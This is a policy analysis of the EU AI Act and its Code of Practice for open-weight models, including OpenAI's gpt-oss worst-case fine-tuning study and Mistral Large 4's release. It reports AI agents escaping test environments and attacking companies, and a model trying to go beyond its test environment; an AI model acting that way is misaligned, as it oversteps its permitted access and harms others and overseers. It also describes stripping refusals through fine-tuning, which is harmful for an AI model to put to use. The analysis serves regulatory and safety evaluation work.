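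## The EU AI Act: an open-source exemption that ends at systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also imposes mainly process duties on developers of general-purpose models. Unlike SB 53, it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find as well as describe them. A developer that publishes a model on open-source terms has fewer duties than one that hosts it, unless the law classes the model as having systemic risk.

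Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued in July 2025. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, and it intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Which models and developers the Act covers

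The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission uses training compute as a first indication, so a model probably qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The Act does not cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it can only transcribe speech, but it does cover a model below the threshold that has unusually broad abilities.

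The duties fall on the model's "provider", usually the company that develops the model and supplies it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Uploading the weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as supplying the model. The provider is then the developer rather than the site that stores the file.

### What open release excuses

Article 53(1) gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, and Article 54 gives providers outside the EU a fifth. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source models from three of these five duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

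| Duty | Other models without systemic risk | Open-source models without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results (53(1)(a)) | Yes | Excused | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model (53(1)(b)) | Yes | Excused | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (53(1)(c)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
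| Publish a summary of the training data (53(1)(d)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere (54) | Yes | Excused | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, and assess and reduce systemic risks (52 and 55) | No | No | Yes |

The Act justifies the exemption in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. Recital 102 credits open models with contributing to research, innovation and economic growth. It also considers them highly transparent if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Recital 104 says two duties remain because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data the developer trained it on or how it complied with copyright law. The law firm Steptoe (2024) points out that the copyright duty applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place.

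The transparency argument is only partly convincing. Anyone who has the weights can measure what a model does, but can't learn from them which dangerous capabilities the developer tested for or what it found. The technical documentation would contain that information, but the exemption means the developer doesn't have to prepare it.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines give examples of licence terms that would disqualify it:

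- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on redistributing the model;
- a requirement to obtain a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users;
- a requirement to obtain separate commercial licences for particular uses.

The developer must also not make money from access to the model, a condition based on recital 103. A model that is free for academic use but paid for commercial use fails this test. So does a model available only on the developer's own website if the developer charges for access or shows advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data in return for access usually fails the test too. The developer can still sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the model itself remains free.

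A developer can prohibit dangerous uses in the licence without losing the exemption, provided the safety terms are proportionate. The developer can also verify users' identities before they download the model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The French consultancy inno3 considers this definition of openness too weak because it does not require developers to publish their training data or enough information to rebuild the model. It also warns of "open washing", in which companies call a model open but restrict its use, and cites Meta's Llama as an example. The Commission's licence conditions deal with many such restrictions. The complaint about training data still stands, since a summary of the data contains much less information than the data itself.

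### Where the exemption ends

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria that include its size, benchmark results and number of users.

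The exemption ends entirely when a model poses systemic risk. According to recital 104, a model's transparency and open-source licence are then not sufficient reason to excuse its provider from the Act's obligations. This fits the reasons for the exemption, because publishing a model makes it easier to study without making it less dangerous.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate how much compute they will use before the main training run, so a notification can come long before there is a finished model to test. A developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities can take it out of the systemic-risk class. The Commission won't accept safeguards, existing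 or planned, as grounds for that argument, so evidence that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests can't change its classification.

Article 55 sets out what the developer must do:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to look for weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

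None of these duties sets a measurable standard that a developer must meet. The guidelines call for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate" to the risks, so perfunctory compliance is not enough, but they don't specify the level of risk at which a developer must stop. A separate code of practice sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties.

The duties last for the model's whole life, from the start of its main training run through its use by others. A developer that has published the weights must therefore keep assessing risks from copies it can neither monitor nor withdraw. Cybersecurity can stop thieves from releasing the model before the developer decides whether to publish it, but it can't keep published weights secret.

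### Removing refusals under the one-third test

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

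A hypothetical company trains a model on 50 trillion tokens and publishes it. The model has 100 billion active parameters, which are the ones it uses for any one token. An outsider then removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens.

- Original training: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes systemic risk, so the company has every duty in the table.
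- Threshold for modifiers: a third of that, or 10^25 FLOP.
- The stranger's fine-tuning: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 6 × 10^18 FLOP.

The threshold is about 1.7 million times the compute the stranger used for fine-tuning, so the stranger does not become a provider under this test. Even the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is more than 500,000 times what the stranger used.

The result would be much the same for a larger or smaller model, because the number of parameters cancels out and the test depends on whether the modifier trained on a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage. It accepts that few modifications may currently meet the test, but expects the test to matter more as modifiers use more computing power.

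A stranger who removes a model's refusals could still arguably count as a provider. Removing them from a model that can explain how to make a pathogen may well change its systemic risk significantly, and the computing test is only an indication. But the Commission presumes that a new provider's modified version of a systemic-risk model also has systemic risk, so an anonymous hobbyist would have to notify the Commission and carry out evaluations designed for the world's largest AI developers. A hobbyist who gives the model away may also fall outside the definition of a provider, which requires commercial activity. The Commission seems unlikely to treat anyone but a business as a provider on this basis.

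That leaves responsibility with the original provider, much as SB 1047's rule on derivatives would have done. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, such as the removal of refusals, so a risk assessment under Article 55 that ignored them would be hard to defend. However, the guidelines don't make this explicit, and a court could disagree.

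The stranger may still be subject to other law. The guidelines do not deal with liability, and national criminal law can apply to someone who knowingly helps an attacker. The company could also sue if the stranger broke a safety term in its licence. If the stranger turns the model into a chatbot and sells access to it in the EU, the Act's rules for AI systems apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes one of these rules, a duty to inform users that they are dealing with AI, which does not require the stranger to restore the model's refusals.

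A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 addresses the problem more directly, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban applies to placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, regardless of how much computing power went into them. It may not cover someone who posts only altered weights, because the Act distinguishes models from the systems built with them. It also doesn't cover a text model that explains how to make a weapon.

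### The case for the exemption and the trouble with counting compute

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition that open source contributes to research, innovation and growth. Open release can help competition, since a small company can adapt a downloaded model without depending on a larger rival's service. It also lets outsiders examine models. Lermen, Yang, Dombrowski and their colleagues could measure how easily refusals can be removed because they could download and alter the models.

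The exemption has little effect on safety. It spares a developer from preparing two sets of documents and paying for a representative. Developers of hosted models without systemic risk have no duties under Article 55 either, so abolishing the exemption would not make anyone test a smaller open-weight model for dangerous capabilities. Which models the law classifies as having systemic risk matters much more.

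Training compute is a crude measure of systemic risk. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* objects that an efficient model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP may be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it, and Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047. The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. Some very large open-weight models exceed the threshold. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B.

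Smaller models can stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold and still be useful to an attacker. Llama 3.3, which the Financial Times stripped of its safeguards, has 70 billion parameters. By the usual formula, a model of that size reaches the threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The counting rules do not require the developer to include the computing that went into the larger model, even though the smaller one may inherit much of its ability.

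The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise as the field advances. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP but trails the leaders could therefore argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission agreed, an open-weight version could qualify for the exemption again, even though a competitor's release of a better model does not make it less useful for a biological attack.

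The Commission can respond by designating individual models or changing the thresholds. Designation works best before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500 still lists the duties of general-purpose model providers as already applying. While legislators were negotiating the Omnibus, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over these providers.

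The Commission can now demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can order a model recalled from the market, but a recall would not retrieve copies of an open-weight model. This limitation could matter because corrective orders may be more common than major fines in the first year, as Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

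Companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. A European company could file such a complaint against the developer of an open-weight model it had downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about 10 companies received requests about safety and about 20 received requests about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives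 more than 30 for the copyright requests alone. That may be the combined total, since cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports more than 30 companies for both subjects together.

The safety questions covered independent testing, security and the monitoring of models after release. The publisher of an open-weight model would struggle to answer the monitoring question, because it can do little more than search hosting sites for altered copies and read reports of misuse.

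The best-documented enforcement so far concerns hosted models. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies. Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said formal investigations might follow. In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases.

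The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that Chinese companies were among those that received questions, but she did not say whether any questions concerned published weights. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Earlier in the year, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

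Foreign developers of open-weight models will be harder to supervise than foreign hosts. If a model is exempt, its developer needs no representative in the EU, so the AI Office may have nobody within its jurisdiction to contact. A developer can also clearly prohibit others from distributing or using its model in the EU. Under the guidelines, the first company to build the model into a product for the EU market then becomes the model's provider. If the model has systemic risk, that company takes on the Article 55 duties for a model it did not train. People in the EU can still download the weights from a site that does not block EU users.

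## The EU Code of Practice applied to a model about to be published

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague about how. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies the detail in ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies, though following the code is not conclusive evidence.

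The commitments are the same for hosted and open-weight models, but many of them work best when the developer can still correct a mistake after release. In a hypothetical example, a company has signed the code and plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold for systemic risk. It intends to train the model to refuse questions about weapons and to publish the weights on 1 September 2027.

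### Notification and the framework

On 15 February the company settles its plans and learns that the run will cross the threshold. Under Article 52 it has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it does so on 1 March. Under the code, it must then approve a safety and security framework both within four weeks of the notification (29 March) and at least two weeks before release (18 August), so the effective deadline is 29 March.

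The framework describes how the company will assess risks, which levels of risk it will accept, and what safeguards it will need at each level. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. It therefore has to choose its criteria before it has finished the model or spent most of the money. It can change them later, but it has to record how and why.

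Once the model is on the market, the company must review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if its safeguards are likely to become much less effective. Any stricter framework that results from a review can only help with the next model.

### Testing what an attacker could get

The company must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The code lists "release and distribution strategies" and a model's vulnerability to having its guardrails removed among the things that can create these risks. The company must therefore consider publication as part of the risk assessment, not as a separate business decision made afterward.

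For each risk, the developer writes scenarios. In one, a small group without training in virology downloads a copy of the model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and asks it for help producing a pathogen.

The scenario determines how hard the testers must try. Samwald and colleagues require them to be at least as able as the relevant "misuse actors" to draw out what the model can do, and mention fine-tuning as one method. If the company only hosted the model and sold no fine-tuning, those actors would mostly be limited to prompts. After publication, they can also alter the weights or use a copy altered by someone more skilled. In the notation R(M, A, B), the tests must include modifications in A and use a realistic attacker's budget for B. OpenAI ran tests of this kind before publishing gpt-oss.

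A refusal score for the release version can't replace these tests. The code generally counts all versions of a model that contribute to its systemic risk, including advanced versions with few safeguards or none. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This comparison is close to the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured.

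Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. The company can skip outside evaluation if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

Outsiders can keep testing the model after publication, and the company can learn a great deal from them, but it can no longer use the results to decide whether to publish.

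### The decision under Commitments 4 and 5

Commitment 4 requires the company to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and to proceed only if they are. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities. It must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and for the possibility that someone will bypass or disable its safeguards.

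Suppose the company's second tier for biological weapons begins where a novice with the model can complete laboratory planning tasks that a novice with a search engine cannot. Its framework rules out releasing a model in that tier unless safeguards reliably keep novices from getting this help. In tests, novices using the release version do no better than those with a search engine, but novices using a version without refusals complete twice as many tasks. Whether the company can publish the model depends on how far it can rely on the refusals as a safeguard.

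Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and the company must choose them with the model's "release and distribution strategy" in mind. Publication exposes safeguards to more kinds of attack, so they need to be stronger. The purpose of these safeguards under Commitment 5 is to ensure that systemic risks are acceptable, so "sufficiently robust" must mean robust enough for that purpose. The code also requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. It is therefore hard to read the phrase about release strategy as allowing a lower standard for publishers because they, unlike hosts, can't run filters or close accounts.

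Measure 5.1 gives examples of safeguards, and the more established ones fare very differently after publication.

| Safeguard | Effect once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Lasts until someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Filtering prompts and answers | Works only if the person running the model keeps the filter |
| Training the model to refuse | Lasts until someone removes the refusals by fine-tuning |
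| Widening access in stages, with the weights private at first | Ends |
| Giving others tools to reduce the risk | Still helps people who want to use them |

(The code's own example of data filtering concerns data that teaches a model bad behaviour, rather than dangerous knowledge, but its wording covers both.)

If the model's refusals are as easy to remove as Llama 2's were, they are not sufficiently robust against the novices in the company's scenario, who can download a copy with the refusals already removed. The company then has to judge the model by its worst-case capability, meaning what it can do without refusals, and on that basis the model is in the second tier.

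The company can't publish this model as it stands. It can host the model if refusals, filters and monitoring together reduce the risk enough, retrain it without the dangerous material and repeat the assessment, or keep the weights private until it has a better safeguard. If none of this works, it must not release the model at all. The code doesn't prohibit open weights or specify a maximum level of risk, yet a company that follows its steps honestly can end up with a duty not to publish. SB 1047's prohibition on unreasonable risk would probably have led to the same result, but a court would have set the limit, whereas under the code the company does.

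This freedom is the weakest part of Commitment 4. A less careful company could set its second tier above the level of any current model, and its model would pass. The company would have to justify the tier to the AI Office, and the code calls for state-of-the-art frameworks, so a tier far more permissive than other developers' would at least stand out.

The company might argue instead that publication adds little risk, because other open-weight models already offer the same help. The code allows the company to consider what competing models can do. It also reduces several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but a rival's open-weight model will rarely qualify as the reference. The company would need all the information required for a full risk assessment of the rival's model, and the weights are only part of that information. The company could use its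 own older model as the reference, but if that model was only ever hosted, publishing the new one is a difference that could increase the risk.

Measure 4.2 lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to an unacceptable risk, but neither can retrieve copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. The measure also requires that risks "will remain acceptable", so before publishing, the company has to consider attacks that people may invent while copies are still circulating.

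### The model report

The company records its decision in a model report, where it must explain why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and what foreseeable conditions would make this explanation false. For an open-weight model, one such condition might be that someone discovers how to restore filtered-out knowledge with far fewer resources. The company would then have to update its report and could warn people, but the model would stay in use.

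The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The code does not require the company to wait for the office to approve the report, or even to read it. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company immediately sends a shorter one with its reasons for proceeding. This extension is a minor convenience for a company that hosts its model, but when a company publishes the weights, the detailed test results could reach the regulator three weeks after the last chance to act on them. The AI Office could reasonably refuse such delays when the release includes the weights.

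### Monitoring and incident reports without users

After release, the company must gather information about what the model can do and how people use it. Samwald and colleagues give eleven examples of how to do this. Some depend on running the model, such as logging prompts and answers. One, the monitoring of hidden reasoning, expressly concerns models whose weights are not public. The publisher can still use several of the others:

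- search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse;
- offer rewards for reporting weaknesses;
- set up channels for users and victims to report harm;
- support outside research on the model.

If the company runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor that as well. The chatbot's logs would show what ordinary customers ask for, but somebody planning an attack has good reason to use a downloaded copy instead. Searching repositories is more promising, since 10a Labs found altered models, and the applications that use them, on public sites. Searches can reveal that an altered copy exists and roughly how popular it is, but not what people ask it in private.

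Under the code, monitoring lasts until the model's retirement "from being made available on the market". The company could take down its download page, announce the model's retirement and argue that it no longer has to monitor copies that thousands of people still run. The Commission's guidelines weaken that argument because they apply the Act's duties to the model's whole life, including its use by others.

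The deadlines for reporting serious incidents start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. It then has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A company that hosts its model might learn of an incident from its own logs, but one that publishes its model may hear nothing until a police report or news story names it, which could be months after the event. Even then, the copy involved may have a different name.

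The company must eventually explain which inputs led to the harm and which safeguards failed, but those inputs are on the attacker's computer. The code requires this information only "to the best of" the company's knowledge and lets it record what is missing, so an honest report could leave most of this information out. While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. To resolve it, the company must take measures to put the harm right, where possible, and to reduce the related risk. A publisher can do little more than ask hosting sites to delete an altered copy, warn likely victims and make its next model safer.

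### Security duties that end with an open release

Commitment 6 requires the company to protect its weights from thieves and insiders until it publishes or securely deletes them. The threats it must consider include a group with roughly the abilities of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months to work and a budget of up to €1 million. For this model, the protection matters until 1 September. If the weights were stolen in July, while testing was still under way, the company would no longer control whether they were published.

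A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense in terms of marginal risk, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But it means one developer's open release can remove security duties for every signatory with a weaker model, including those that never publish weights. The developer of the stronger model need not have signed the code or followed any of its steps.

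The meaning of "inferior" is unclear when models have different strengths. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives an example from October 2026, when the French company Mistral had released only a hosted preview of its Large 4 model. The preview scored 38 on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while Xiaomi's downloadable MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46. But on one test of cybersecurity skills, Large 4 scored 82% and Xiaomi's model 79%. Mistral would have had no duty under Commitment 6 to protect Large 4 if the models were compared on the general index, but it might have had one if they were compared on the cybersecurity test.

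Comparing models separately on each type of dangerous capability would be safer than comparing their averages, since someone who steals a model for cyberattacks doesn't care how it does on law or finance. The exemption is also likely to apply to more models over time. If the best open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best hosted ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, a leading hosted model could lose the code's protection within about a year of its release. Article 55 of the Act still requires adequate cybersecurity and contains no such exception.

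### Paperwork and evidence

A company can satisfy much of the code by writing documents, and critics of process duties worry that firms will get good at writing documents instead of making their models safe. Writing a framework is not difficult. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a public-domain template based mainly on the code, with example language and placeholders. METR offers it as a starting point, not an ideal framework, but a company in a hurry could submit it with only the names changed. The company also chooses its own risk tiers, runs many of the tests and judges the results.

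AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the code turns the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards that will probably make companies' practices safer. A duty to produce evidence before release also matters more for open-weight models. A host that skips a test before launch can run it afterwards and still act on the result, but a publisher that tests after release is too late to prevent anything. The invented company would not have known that its model doubled novices' success if it had tested only the version with refusals.

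A company can't produce that result from a template, because someone has to run the experiment. The company must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request, which makes a superficial test easier to spot. A company can still run good tests and then set a lax limit, but this leaves a written record that it knew what its model could do, and the Commission can demand that record.

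### Who has signed, and Mistral Large 4

The European Commission's list of signatories includes several companies that publish weights, among them Mistral, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign, even though signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, adds that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either. Z.AI, Moonshot and Xiaomi are also missing from the Commission's list. In the comparison by Tom's Hardware, every open-weight model that scored above Large 4 on the general index came from a Chinese developer absent from the list. The Act can still apply to these companies, but they have not promised to follow the steps described above.

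Mistral is therefore the signatory most worth watching. It offered Large 4 through its own servers from 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion parameters, about 52 billion of them active for any one token. By the usual formula, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 32 trillion tokens. news.at found that Mistral's documents did not show how the company classifies Large 4 under the AI Act. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, the company's page for the previous model, lists that model as a general-purpose AI model and does not mention systemic risk.

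Large 4 probably falls outside the open-source exemption, however it is classified, because Mistral requires a separate commercial licence from anyone who wants to offer it as a service to others. Under the Commission's guidelines, such terms disqualify a model from the exemption.

Parts of the release resemble what the code asks for. Mistral kept the weights private for the first three weeks, and Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reported that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would test a less restricted version during that time. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the model had tried to go beyond its test environment and the company had prevented it. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* says testing with governments and corporate users helped improve the model's performance. How much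 the less restricted version could help an attacker would matter more for Commitment 4. Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards accordingly.

Mistral's main safety figure is a refusal rate of 96.6%, which it calls the highest among open models. news.at describes this as the share of malicious cyberattack requests that the model declines, while the Russian article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) describes it as an average over three general tests of harmful requests. Under either description, it is Mistral's own measurement of refusals and doesn't show whether they would withstand the fine-tuning attacks named in Measure 5.1. Mistral also warns that the download doesn't automatically include the protections on its own servers, and that anyone who runs the model has to add their own.

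Mistral has a serious argument for publishing anyway. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 solved 93% of a set of security exercises on which leading hosted models scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and a model that refuses to help with this is of little use to them. The same ability also helps attackers, and Stock accepts that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access".

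## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst version before release

A developer can learn something about what others will do with its model by modifying the model before releasing the weights. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with 117 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes what the company found.

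Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that these refusal rates apply only to the released version. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model gave no unsafe answers to requests about violent crime in the company's standard test. After the researchers fine-tuned it to comply with unsafe prompts, it refused almost none of them and kept its general ability.

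### The threshold and the imagined attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, because the model was far from High in that category and a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

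The researchers made one altered version of the model for each of the two fields, removing its refusals and training it further in the relevant skills. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High in both fields. If the altered model did worse than o3, it was presumably below High too. The margin for error was small in biology, because OpenAI had treated another of its hosted models, ChatGPT Agent, as High since July 2025. The researchers also compared gpt-oss in biology with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

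### Results in biology and cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues ran four biology tests of their own.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against the experts | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | About equal |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | Below | About equal to Kimi K2 |
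| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below | Clearly above |

The released version scored zero on the questions requiring long written answers because it refused them all, while the altered version beat the experts. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model search the web.

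The altered model scored below o3 on every test except the multiple-choice questions, where it was one point ahead. The model card instead shows o3 ahead on those questions, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The card's results are for the release version of gpt-oss, and the study's are for a slightly earlier one. Wallace and colleagues warn that the margin of error on some tests is several points wide, so neither difference means much.

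SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. On professional-level exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the altered model scored three points lower than o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Gpt-oss failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

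An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve in which the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α is less than 1 if repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason. If *p* were 5% and the attempts were independent (α = 1), about 27 attempts would give a 75% chance of success. If α were 0.5, it would take about 730. For the professional exercises, the researchers estimated that a 75% success rate would take 367 attempts. A well-resourced attacker searching open-source code on its own machines might be able to make that many, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

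OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The company published the weights on 5 August 2025.

### How much the test can prove

The test measures what an attacker could do with the model once its refusals are gone, so a regulator could in principle build a requirement on it.

Like any developer's attack on its own model, OpenAI's test gives only a lower bound on R(M, A, B). Wallace and colleagues say they were looking for the "ceiling" on misuse, but the model card describes the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds. The result is more reassuring the more skilled the testers were and the harder they tried.

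OpenAI's researchers were capable, and they assumed a large budget that few real attackers in 2025 would have exceeded. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The imagined attacker could therefore have had as much computing power as the original training run used. Such an attacker still might not have been able to build the model, because the $4.2 million leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

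The attempt was weaker in other respects. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they gave the model only simple tools. They also did not retrain it on the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

Better tools may be the larger problem, because people can attach them to the same weights years later. Web search already accounted for much of the improvement in biology, and search tools will get better. The model card lists gpt-oss's restriction to text as a limitation on laboratory use, but a user could have a second model describe images to it. A regulator relying on a test like this would have to decide how much future progress to allow for, and there is no obvious way to calculate that.

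OpenAI was also judging a model that it wanted to release. It set the threshold, did the fine-tuning, chose most of the tests and interpreted the scores. SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They received an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It added the test with unpublished protocols as a result of this review.

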